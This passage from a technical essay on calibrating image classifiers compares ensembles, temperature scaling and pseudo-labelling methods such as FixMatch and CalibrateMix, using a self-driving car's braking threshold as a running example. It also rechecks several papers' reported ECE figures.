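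Adding networks to an ensemble can worsen its ECE even as its Brier score improves. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with Mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.440 and then 0.432. Choosing the ensemble's size by ECE would have meant picking the single network, which had the worst Brier score. When they fitted a temperature after averaging, using only 50 validation images, the ECE of the larger ensembles was about 3%.

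In other cases, more variety among members helps. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, distorted the training images differently for each member and mixed in some undistorted ones. This improved both calibration and accuracy, on ordinary and unfamiliar images. More disagreement increases L, so added variety should help only while the members are overconfident.

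### Noise, fog and blur

The case for ensembles is strongest under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods. They used 20-layer ResNets for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet, and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities.

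On lightly distorted images, several methods had similarly low ECE. On heavily distorted ones, ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary images, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortions became stronger. In a separate test on advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a range of values for each weight performed better under shift than ensembles, but it was difficult to use with larger networks.

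The gap formula suggests why averaging copes better with unfamiliar images than a fixed temperature does. A temperature fitted to ordinary images applies the same correction to every image. An ensemble loses more confidence when its members disagree more, and they tend to disagree more about unfamiliar images. This adjustment needs no labels or refitting. It doesn't help when all members make the same mistake. If every network confidently classifies an object as background, the ensemble will too.

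Ensembles are also poorly calibrated on distorted images. Wen and colleagues' ordinary ensemble had an average ECE of 9.8% on distorted copies of CIFAR-10, compared with 0.78% on the originals. Mixup, which had worsened calibration on the originals, reduced the average on distorted images to 8.0%, and CAMixup reduced it to 4.4%. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, Mixup lowered ECE from 13.8% to 8.9%. Networks become more overconfident as images get worse, so a method that makes them underconfident on clear images can improve their calibration on distorted ones. A single ECE for all weather conditions would hide this trade-off.

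One result seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues. When Rahaman and Thiery tested their Mixup networks, again trained on 1,000 images, on noisy copies of CIFAR-10, ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the ensemble, and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. The ensemble probably did worse than single networks because Mixup had made its members so underconfident that moderate noise didn't make them overconfident, and averaging lowered confidence further. The advantage of ensembles under shift therefore depends on the members being overconfident on the shifted images, which is usual for networks trained in the ordinary way but not guaranteed.

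### One larger network instead

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one, so its advantage might come simply from its size. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by training single networks with twice as many filters per layer. On moderately and heavily distorted images, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

This is good evidence, though the comparison wasn't exactly equal. Doubling the filters gives most layers about four times as many weights, while the ensembles had ten times as many. But Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, so the extra weights can't explain much of the ensembles' benefit.

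The result may not hold for newer designs, some of which are well calibrated or even underconfident without any averaging. Hekler and colleagues, for example, found that ConvNeXt was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Averaging several ConvNeXts would presumably make them more underconfident on those photographs, and someone would have to raise the ensemble's confidence afterwards.

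If the only aim is a low ECE on images like those in the validation set, a single network recalibrated with a fitted temperature does at least as well as an ensemble, as the CIFAR-100 comparison showed, and needs far less computation. The ensemble is more accurate, scores better under proper scoring rules and usually has smaller errors under shift, but ECE on ordinary test images doesn't measure any of these advantages.

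An ensemble of M networks takes about M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and M times as much storage. In a car, the extra computation has to finish between camera frames or run on additional hardware.

BatchEnsemble needs fewer computing resources than separate networks because all members share the same main weights, with a small adjustment for each one. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, its ECE with four members was 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 12.9% on the distorted copies, against 0.78% and 9.8% for four separate networks. Engineers can also reduce computation by spreading the members over successive video frames or training one network to imitate an ensemble.

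### One worried member and the brakes

For the braking decision, the averaged pedestrian probability matters more than the ensemble's confidence. The car brakes when this probability is above 1/1,001. If four members give an image a probability of 0.0001 and a fifth gives it 0.01, the average is about 0.002 and the car brakes, although all five members predict "no pedestrian". Because the threshold is so low, a probability above about 0.005 from one of the five members is enough to stop the car, whatever the others give. This helps the car brake for pedestrians that most members miss, but it also causes more false alarms.

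Recalibration can remove this protection. Averaged predictions are often underconfident, so the fitted temperature is often below 1. With two classes, T = 0.5 squares the odds, which turns a probability of 0.002 into about 0.000004, and the car drives on. If pedestrians appear in 1% of such images, the expected loss per image is 10 for driving on and about 1 for braking. Yet if one image in 1,000 were of this kind, the mistake would add only 0.00001 to the calibration error of the pedestrian probability, and the temperature could still lower the ensemble's overall ECE by several points.

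## Three teacher networks labelling images for their successors

An ensemble can also label training images for other networks. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, tested how this affects accuracy and calibration. They call self-driving cars and video surveillance "high-regret situations" that require well-calibrated models, but they don't define regret or quantify the harm from any mistake. Their experiments use ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles.

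### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Labelling images by hand is slow and expensive, while unlabelled images are often plentiful. Semi-supervised training uses both labelled and unlabelled images. A simple method is to train a network on the labelled images, run it on the unlabelled ones, and treat some of its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Self-training repeats this process in rounds. A teacher network labels images, a student network trains on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together, and the student becomes the teacher for the next round.

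A pseudo-label can be soft or hard. If the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for car, truck and ship, the soft pseudo-label is that whole vector and the hard one is "car". *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes hard labels as the dominant choice, and Ghosh and colleagues use them. A hard label omits the teacher's uncertainty, so the student learns to give "car" a probability close to 1.

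The photographs come from STL-10, a collection with 5,000 labelled training images, 8,000 test images and 100,000 unlabelled images, each 96 pixels square. git-disl's *The STL-10 dataset* lists the ten classes as airplane, bird, car, cat, deer, dog, horse, monkey, ship and truck. Stanford, which hosts the collection, describes the unlabelled images as coming from "a similar but different distribution". Some show objects that belong to none of the ten classes, so any pseudo-label for them is wrong. Because the collection has no true labels for the unlabelled images, nobody can directly check how many of their pseudo-labels are right.

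### Choosing images by entropy

Ghosh and colleagues keep only the unlabelled images about which the ensemble is most certain, and they measure certainty by entropy. For a probability vector p with K classes, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10.

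Low entropy usually goes with high confidence, but the two can rank images differently. An image with class probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) has an entropy of 0.67, while one with (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has 0.82. Selection by entropy would take the first image before the second, although its confidence is lower, because its probability is split between only two classes.

Averaging makes this selection stricter. Suppose two teachers give an image a probability of 0.98 for "car" and 0.02 for "truck", and a third gives the reverse. Each teacher's entropy is about 0.10, so any of them alone might accept the image. Their average is (0.66, 0.34), with an entropy of 0.64, so the ensemble would probably reject it. The ensemble would still accept a confident mistake shared by all three teachers.

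The full method works as follows:

1. Draw three random samples of 4,000 images from the 5,000 labelled ones. Train a different network on each: ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 (a small convolutional network) and Wide-ResNet-50.
2. Run all three on the unlabelled images and average their probability vectors.
3. Keep the 10,000 images with the lowest entropy, and label each with the class that has the largest averaged probability.
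4. Add these images to the labelled ones, draw new samples, and train the three networks again.
5. Repeat with 20,000 pseudo-labelled images and then with 30,000. The current ensemble relabels images chosen in earlier rounds.

Ghosh and colleagues call the sampling in the first step "subsampling". They also ran the method without it, so every network trained on all the images. In a third experiment, each network's only teacher was itself.

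### More accurate and more overconfident

The first round below uses only the true labels, and the last adds 30,000 pseudo-labels. All figures are for the test images.

| Prediction | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Calibration error, first round | Calibration error, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 72.2% | 74.1% | 0.134 | 0.166 |
| EfficientNet-B0 alone | 67.2% | 73.7% | 0.050 | 0.094 |
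| Wide-ResNet-50 alone | 63.7% | 70.4% | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| Ensemble, no subsampling | 70.5% | 77.4% | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble, subsampling | 70.5% | 78.9% | −0.013 | 0.051 |

Ghosh and colleagues define "calibration error" as overall accuracy minus mean confidence, which is the average gap with its sign reversed, not ECE. By that formula, the positive values in the table would mean underconfidence, even though they describe neural networks as typically overconfident.

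The reported figures show that the printed formula has the wrong sign. In the last round with subsampling, the three members had a mean accuracy of 76.4% and a mean calibration error of 0.126. If the error were accuracy minus confidence, the members' mean confidence would be 63.8% and the ensemble's would be 73.8%. But an ensemble's confidence can't be higher than its members' mean confidence. If the error is confidence minus accuracy, the members' mean confidence is 89.0% and the ensemble's is 84.0%, which is possible. The reported values must therefore be confidence minus accuracy, the average gap as defined earlier, and positive values mean overconfidence.

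On this reading, all five predictions became more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. ResNet-18 on its own gained 1.9 points of accuracy and 5.1 points of confidence, and Wide-ResNet-50 on its own gained 6.7 and 12.1. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels make models less well calibrated, and the members of both ensembles followed the same pattern from the first round to the last.

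The paper also says that a lower calibration error is better, which is wrong for negative values. A network with 80% accuracy and 50% confidence would score −0.30 and rank best in the table. Taking absolute values solves this problem but hides the subsampled ensemble's change to slight overconfidence in the second round, because its error is 0.013 in both the first and second rounds. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Before EfficientNet-B0 saw any pseudo-labels, its gap was 0.050, about the same as the best ensemble's at the end, but it was nearly 12 points less accurate.

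### Averaging did more than teaching

The ensemble has two jobs in this experiment. It labels images for the next round of students, and its averaged predictions are also what Ghosh and colleagues test. Its better calibration could come from either. Comparing the networks one at a time separates the two effects:

| Average gap in the last round | Trained alone | Taught by ensemble, no subsampling | Taught by ensemble, subsampling |
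|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.136 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.094 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.168 | 0.148 | 0.138 |
| Mean of the three | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| Averaged prediction | not reported | 0.076 | 0.051 |

Without subsampling, the students of the ensemble were no better calibrated on average than networks that taught themselves. Their accuracy was 2.7 points higher, but so was their confidence. With subsampling, their mean gap was 0.016 smaller. In both cases, EfficientNet-B0 ended with a larger gap than when trained alone. Averaging the students' predictions had a much larger effect, reducing the gap from 0.126 to 0.051.

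To save computation in a car, an engineer might train with the ensemble but install only one of the students. That student would have a gap of 0.105 to 0.138, more than twice the ensemble's.

Ghosh and colleagues' table omits the most useful comparison, an average of three self-taught networks. If averaging reduced their gap by the same 0.075, it would fall to 0.068 without any teaching by an ensemble. The claim that an ensemble of teachers improves calibration therefore rests mostly on the effect of averaging, which doesn't depend on teaching.

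The formula for an ensemble's average gap shows how much of the reduction comes from lower confidence and how much from higher accuracy. For the subsampled run:

| Pseudo-labelled images | Members' mean gap | Reduction from lower confidence | Reduction from higher accuracy | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 | 0.066 | 0.053 | −0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
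| 30,000 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.051 |

The ensemble's gap rose by 0.064 over the four rounds. The members' growing overconfidence accounts for 0.020 of this rise, and the shrinking benefit of averaging accounts for the other 0.044. Without subsampling, the benefit of averaging shrank less, and the members' overconfidence accounts for most of the rise.

### How far the figures can be trusted

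Overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others in the average gap, so the subsampled ensemble's ECE in the last round was at least 0.051 and could have been much higher. The single networks' large gaps are good evidence that they were overconfident, but the ensembles' small gaps don't establish how much better calibrated the ensembles were.

Ghosh and colleagues report no repeated runs. With 8,000 test images, the random choice of images usually changes an average gap by less than 0.01, so it can't easily explain the difference between 0.076 and 0.051. Retraining the same networks with other random seeds could change the results more. EfficientNet-B0's gap when trained alone went from 0.050 to 0.079, 0.114 and 0.094, which suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between individual networks mean little. Its apparent deterioration when taught by the ensemble may be only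 this kind of variation.

In the first round, both ensembles have an accuracy of exactly 70.45%, which is odd because their members trained on different data and the subsampled members were each less accurate. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, the first row of the last table is unreliable. The two ensembles' figures differ in the later rounds.

The experiment is weak evidence about high-regret situations. The photographs contain no pedestrians, weapons or road scenes, and the experiment counts every mistake equally. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also covers only the predicted class, so it leaves out the small probabilities of a pedestrian that decide whether a car brakes.

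### Teachers that become too alike

The benefit of averaging shrinks, plausibly because all three students learn from the same pseudo-labels and so should come to agree more often, including when they are wrong.

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one network on outlines of objects and another that could see only small patches of texture, using STL-10 and CIFAR-10 with 100 labelled images per class. They then measured the correlation between the two networks in which test images each got right. It stayed fairly low when each network trained on its own pseudo-labels, but rose when both trained on a shared pool. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) reports the same loss of variety in an ensemble of ten networks for handwritten digits, even though about 94% of the pseudo-labels were correct.

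Sharing labels still clearly helps. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on the combined pseudo-labels of the outline and texture networks reached 67.3% accuracy on STL-10, against 61.2% when the two teachers were ordinary networks. Teachers that start out very different can correct more of each other's mistakes. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' choice of three architectures and may also explain why subsampling helped.

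Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (almost) nothing*, use unlabelled images for the opposite purpose, which is to keep the members of an ensemble different. They give each unlabelled image a different random label for each member, and train the members on these labels as well as on the true labels of the labelled images. With ten members and ten classes, each class is assigned to one member, so the ensemble learns to give every class a probability near 0.1 on the unlabelled images.

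Assigning random labels to the unlabelled images reduced ECE when labelled images were scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of ten 22-layer ResNets had an ECE of 9.6% with ordinary training and 1.0% with the random labels, while accuracy barely changed, from 52.9% to 52.6%. With large labelled sets, the random labels made calibration worse.

Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2023), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, combine disagreement with pseudo-labels. They attach five small classifiers to one network and train them to fit the labelled data while disagreeing as much as possible on the unlabelled data. An example on which they agree anyway is probably an easy one. Its score is the average, over all pairs of different classifiers, of

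$$p^{(i)} \cdot p^{(j)} = \sum_k p^{(i)}_k\, p^{(j)}_k,$$

and the method uses this score in place of confidence to choose which examples to pseudo-label.

In most of the tests, stronger disagreement gave a lower ECE on the unlabelled data. The classifiers measured were trained only on true labels, so these results describe the teachers before any self-training. The score is also not quite a probability, since it is 0.82 instead of 0.9 when all five classifiers give (0.9, 0.1). Part of the lower ECE may come from the score being lower than ordinary confidence.

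The score helped self-training when the labelled examples were unrepresentative. On a mushroom dataset, average accuracy over nine runs was 69.5% without pseudo-labels. It fell to 59.5% when Odonnat and colleagues selected pseudo-labels by ordinary confidence above 0.8, and rose to 71.4% when they selected them by agreement. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 to 10 points. When the labelled examples were a random sample, the two selection methods gave similar accuracy.

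### Correcting the teacher first

Ghosh and colleagues suggest temperature scaling as future work. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) applies it to a single teacher, choosing the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on validation data. It then accepts pseudo-labels whose entropy is below a fitted threshold.

Dividing the logits of the averaged prediction by a temperature would probably change little in the original method. With two classes, it leaves the images in the same order of entropy, so a method that keeps a fixed number of images and gives them hard labels would choose the same images and labels as before. With ten classes, the order can change, so the method may choose different images, but each image's label stays the same. Temperature matters more when images are selected by a fixed threshold or when the student learns from soft labels.

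Soft labels pass the teacher's calibration on to the student, according to *Better (pseudo-)labels for semi-supervised instance segmentation* (2024). To prevent this, the paper adjusts the teacher's probabilities by the gap between accuracy and confidence for each class. The gap is signed, unlike in ECE, so that the correction goes in the right direction.

Overconfidence doesn't always grow during self-training. *FARCLUSS* (2025) studies semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and uses a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's recent weights. The teacher's binned ECE on the unlabelled photographs fell from 4.57% to 3.61% during training. The kind of teacher and the task both differ from those in the STL-10 experiments, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it is evidence that pseudo-labels don't always worsen calibration.

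### Five teachers for street scenes

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues ran a test more relevant to self-driving in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, which appeared in June 2021, shortly before the paper by Ghosh and colleagues. They used five networks as teachers for street scenes and reported binned ECE. They trained the networks on images from a computer game and tested them on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of German streets. In another test, they trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD, a collection of driving images that includes night, rain and snow.

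| Training and test images | Members' mean ECE | Ensemble's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Game, game | 0.21% | 1.02% |
| Game, Cityscapes | 6.08% | 1.1% |
| Cityscapes, Cityscapes | 1.16% | 0.29% |
| Cityscapes, BDD | 4.56% | 1.09% |

Averaging reduced ECE by about three quarters or more under distribution shift. It raised ECE only on the game images, where the members were already almost perfectly calibrated. That increase is what one would expect if averaging made the predictions underconfident. These results show much more directly than the average gaps on STL-10 that an ensemble can be a well-calibrated teacher.

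Cygert and colleagues then labelled every pixel on which the ensemble's confidence was at least 0.9. On Cityscapes this covered 70.1% of the pixels, and 92.6% of those labels were correct. They retrained a single network on these labels and measured its overlap score, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The score was 40.4% before retraining, 41.2% after retraining on the network's own labels, and 44.0% after retraining on the ensemble's. They give no ECE for the retrained network, so it is unclear whether the ensemble's calibration carried over to it.

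Some classes also got worse, which the average does not show. The retrained network's score fell from 11.0% to zero for bicycles, from 27.4% to 15.0% for motorcycles, and from 19.6% to 14.5% for riders. Cygert and colleagues suggest that the teachers recognized these classes so poorly that they produced very few confident labels for them. In the transfer from Cityscapes to BDD, where the network was already better at finding bicycles, its bicycle score rose from 42.6% to 53.4%. Selecting only confident predictions can remove the road users that are hardest to recognize from the training data. Because these road users cover few pixels, the student's overall ECE could stay low even if the student no longer detected them.

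## FixMatch and later methods that learn from unlabelled images

The teachers in the STL-10 experiment labelled thousands of images at a time, and their students then trained on them for a whole round. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a method without rounds, in which a single network labels images and learns from them at every training step:

1. Take 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.
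2. Make a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it slightly and, half the time, flipping it left to right. Compute the network's probabilities for this copy.
3. If the largest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this step.
4. Make a heavily altered copy of the same image with random distortions, and blank out part of it.
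5. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the pseudo-label a higher probability on the heavily altered copy, and the true labels a higher probability on the labelled images.

Let u be an unlabelled image, α(u) its lightly altered copy, A(u) its heavily altered copy, and c the class that the network predicts for α(u). The loss for the image is

$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c(A(u)) & \text{if } \max_k p_k(\alpha(u)) \ge 0.95,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

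Without the heavy alteration, the network would have little to learn, because it would train on an answer that it already gives with at least 95% confidence. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, ordinary pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.8%, compared with 5.1% for FixMatch. With only four labels per class, the better of two versions of FixMatch had an average error rate of 11.4%.

Few images pass the threshold early in training, and a fixed threshold can exclude hard classes for a long time. Three later methods relax the threshold. FlexMatch lowers a preset threshold for classes that the network is still learning. FreeMatch derives its thresholds from running averages of the network's confidence. SoftMatch uses weights instead of a cutoff, so less confident pseudo-labels count for less.

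### A loss that rewards confidence

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, explain why such methods tend to produce overconfident networks. Suppose the network predicts the same class for both copies of an image. The pseudo-label c is then also the most probable class for the heavily altered copy, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \max_k p_k(A(u)).$$

This quantity is the min-entropy of the probabilities. It falls whenever the largest probability rises, whether or not that class is correct.

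For example, suppose an image shows a cyclist, but the network predicts "vehicle" with 96% confidence for the lightly altered copy and makes the same prediction for the heavily altered one. Training on the true label would lower the network's confidence in this mistake, while FixMatch raises it.

When the model assigns the two copies different classes, the loss pulls the second prediction towards the first, which can correct a mistake. But Mishra and colleagues found that after early training, the model assigned both copies the same class for more than 80% of the accepted images in FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch.

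They also argue that min-entropy is worse than ordinary entropy because it changes uncertain predictions more strongly, which makes early mistakes harder to correct. With two classes and a top probability of 0.55, the slope of min-entropy is about nine times that of ordinary entropy. At 0.95, ordinary entropy is nearly three times as steep as min-entropy. This part of the argument seems weaker for FixMatch, whose threshold excludes most uncertain images early on, although the heavily altered copy of an accepted image can still be uncertain. FlexMatch and FreeMatch accept more images early, so the problem should be worse for them, but both had a lower ECE than FixMatch on CIFAR-100 and on satellite photographs.

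Hard pseudo-labels can harm the braking decision even when the confidence threshold works as intended. Suppose a network correctly gives some images a pedestrian probability of 0.04. "No pedestrian" passes the threshold with 96% confidence, so FixMatch trains the network to raise that confidence to nearly 1. If the pedestrian probability then falls below 1/1,001, the car drives on, with a regret of about 39 per image. If these images were 1% of the test set, the mistake would add only 0.0004 to the calibration error. Labelled images of the same kind would counteract this training, but semi-supervised methods have few labelled images.

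### Limiting the differences between logits

The remedy that Mishra and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the loss for images whose two copies get the same class. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and a margin m, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big).$$

It is zero as long as no logit is more than m below the largest one. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images, or two per class, it had these effects:

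| Method | Error rate | ECE | Error rate with penalty | ECE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 31.28% | 27.77% | 27.57% | 21.56% |
| FlexMatch | 28.27% | 21.95% | 26.49% | 19.74% |
| FreeMatch | 23.92% | 18.27% | 21.36% | 14.86% |

The penalty reduced ECE in all 18 comparisons and the error rate in 16, across three datasets with two amounts of labelled data for each. The consistency is encouraging, but each figure averages only three runs, and many of the improvements are smaller than the variation between runs.

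For CIFAR-100 the margin was 10, which still allows a confidence of 99.6%. Mishra and colleagues searched for a better margin for FreeMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels and chose 4. A ten-class network that stays within this margin can't have a confidence above 86%, which is close to its accuracy of 87%. ECE fell from 10.49% to 3.74%, the largest relative improvement in the paper, but an adaptive version of ECE, which usually means equal-count bins, fell only from 9.40% to 8.43%. A plausible explanation is that the margin puts most predictions in one or two equal-width bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

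Mishra and colleagues also say that the penalty is harmful when applied to images whose copies the model assigns to different classes. Their results support this for FlexMatch and FreeMatch, but for FixMatch with 200 labels, including those images reduced ECE further, to 19.30%. This assumes that the table swaps the headings for error and ECE for FixMatch, as it appears to.

### The error rate as a ceiling on ECE

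The penalty made the networks both more accurate and better calibrated, and these two improvements are not independent. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy} = \text{error rate}.$$

If a network is wrong on 5% of images and isn't underconfident in any bin, its ECE is therefore at most 5%. Making fewer mistakes lowers this limit, so it can reduce ECE even if the network's confidence doesn't fall.

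If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch's mean confidence was therefore 68.72 + 27.77 = 96.5% without the penalty and 94.0% with it. Of the 6.2-point reduction in ECE, 3.7 points came from higher accuracy and only 2.5 from lower confidence. For FreeMatch, higher accuracy accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points. Overconfidence in every bin is likely for networks with such a high ECE, but not certain.

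Dividing ECE by the error rate is a rough way to compare networks of different accuracy. A ratio of 0.9 means the network's average doubt is a tenth of its error rate. The ratio should not replace a proper scoring rule, because a classifier can lower it by being less confident about everything.

### Mixup and CalibrateMix

Mixup, the training on blended images that made some of the ensembles underconfident, is another possible remedy. It replaces two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ with the blends

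$$\tilde{x} = \gamma x_i + (1-\gamma)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \gamma y_i + (1-\gamma)y_j,$$

where γ is between 0 and 1.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple two-class model and shows that mixup shrinks the fitted weights, which acts much like a temperature above 1. This improves calibration when the model has many parameters relative to its training examples, but worsens it when the model has few, because such a model is already close to calibrated without mixup.

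Blending is riskier with pseudo-labels, because mixing two wrong labels spreads the mistakes to new training images. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 13% of the pseudo-labels used by FixMatch and FlexMatch were still wrong late in training on CIFAR-100, whereas a calibrated network with a threshold of 0.95 would accept at most 5% wrong labels. For both methods, predictions with confidence above 90% were less than 65% accurate. The 65% figure presumably comes from networks trained with very few labels, since FixMatch with 25 labels per class was right on 70% of all test images.

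Their method, CalibrateMix, chooses which images to blend. During training, it tracks each image's margin, which is the logit of its assigned class minus the largest other logit. In each batch, it treats images with above-median margins as easy and the rest as hard, with separate medians for labelled and unlabelled images. It then blends easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, so every blend contains one human label. Within these pairings, it chooses images that the network represents very differently.

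The results for CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class were:

| Training | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 29.88% | 21.19% | 0.71 |
| FixMatch with label smoothing | 29.82% | 17.37% | 0.58 |
| FixMatch with random mixup | 27.17% | 14.78% | 0.54 |
| FixMatch with CalibrateMix | 28.34% | 12.68% | 0.45 |
| Full supervision | 19.42% | 6.77% | 0.35 |

CalibrateMix reduced ECE mainly by lowering confidence, unlike the penalty on logits. The error rate fell by only 1.5 points, while ECE fell by 8.5. ECE was still nearly twice as high as with full supervision.

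Random mixup gave three quarters of this improvement and had a lower error rate than CalibrateMix. With 100 labels per class, its ECE was almost the same as CalibrateMix's, and its error rate was again lower. Choosing pairs carefully mattered more with four labels per class, where random mixup raised FixMatch's error rate from 44.5% to 50.5% and its ECE from 35.9% to 38.1%, while CalibrateMix left both almost unchanged. So the main benefit of careful pairing may be that it prevents mixup from doing harm when pseudo-labels are unreliable.

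The error-rate ceiling can also be used to check published figures. Rahman and colleagues report an ECE of 29.54% for FlexMatch with 25 labels per class, above its error rate of 27.73%. ECE also exceeds the error rate in four of their other eleven tests of FlexMatch on its own. Either these networks were underconfident in some bins, or the two figures come from different runs or contain a mistake. Mishra and colleagues' figures for FlexMatch stay below the ceiling and show better calibration than FixMatch on CIFAR-100, so it is hard to say which method is better calibrated.

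In other cases, underconfidence has an obvious cause. Label smoothing raised SoftMatch's ECE on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class from 2.95% to 6.83%, above its error rate of 5.19%. One would expect this from training an already accurate network to be less certain.

### When unlabelled images improve calibration

On STL-10, Rahman and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that learning from unlabelled images harms calibration:

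| Training on STL-10 | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.41% | 24.14% | 0.70 |
| FixMatch, 4 labels per class | 36.34% | 32.66% | 0.90 |
| FixMatch, 100 labels per class | 6.20% | 4.22% | 0.68 |

With 100 labels per class, FixMatch's ECE was less than a fifth of the supervised network's. But the ratio of ECE to error rate was almost the same for both, so FixMatch's ECE was lower because it made fewer errors, rather than because its confidence scores better reflected the chance of error. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence was 98% for FixMatch and 90% for the supervised network.

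The baseline also differs between the two datasets. CIFAR-100 has a true label for every training image, so comparing FixMatch with full supervision shows the effect of replacing most of those labels with pseudo-labels. Most STL-10 images have no true label, so a supervised network can't use them. Rahman and colleagues don't state how many labels their supervised network used. The STL-10 comparison is closer to the choice facing an engineer who has a few labelled images and is deciding whether to add unlabelled ones. The right baseline for that decision is a network trained on the same few labels.

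Mishra and colleagues' supervised network for CIFAR-100 was also trained on only a few labels, but it was better calibrated than FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, though less accurate. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two papers' results. Mishra and colleagues used Vision Transformers pretrained on other images, whereas Rahman and colleagues used convolutional networks. Pretraining may have left less for the unlabelled images to improve, but neither paper tests this.

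Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method. They trained 18-layer ResNets on half of a dataset's labels, generated pseudo-labels for the other half midway through training, and continued training on both. Pseudo-labels lowered ECE on two of the four datasets and raised it on the other two. Adding mixup after the pseudo-labels improved calibration on all four.

They prove that both effects also occur in their two-class model. When labels are scarce, the fitted weights are very noisy, which makes the probabilities too extreme. If noise contributes as much as the signal to the squared length of the weight vector, the true log-odds are about half the predicted ones. Unlabelled examples average out some of this noise and so improve calibration, if the first classifier's labels are good enough.

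When labels are plentiful, the first classifier is already almost calibrated, and pseudo-labels introduce an error that more data can't remove. Suppose a measurement x is scattered around +1 for pedestrians and −1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. At x = 1, the true probability of a pedestrian is 88%. Pseudo-labelling marks every case above zero as a pedestrian and every case below zero as something else, so the classes no longer overlap, and the average x for "pedestrian" rises from 1 to 1.17. A classifier fitted with this average and the same standard deviation gives a probability of 91% at x = 1. It is overconfident because pseudo-labels make the classes look easier to separate than they are, although the boundary between them is still in the right place.

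### Whether better calibration raises accuracy

Overconfidence could also reduce accuracy by letting more wrong labels pass the threshold. In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) varied FixMatch's threshold and found that the more accurate networks usually had a lower ECE. This correlation is weak evidence that calibration improves accuracy, because making fewer mistakes also lowers the maximum possible ECE.

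They then tried to improve calibration directly. In place of fixed weights in the network's last layer, they learned a range of plausible values for each weight. To label an image, they drew several sets of weights from these ranges, averaged the predictions, and accepted the pseudo-label only if the predictions varied little. They applied this to FixMatch and to UDA, a similar method with soft pseudo-labels:

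| Method and number of CIFAR-100 labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDA, 400 | 44.0% | 59.7% | 49.1% | 31.0% |
| FixMatch, 400 | 56.4% | 59.0% | 36.6% | 33.1% |
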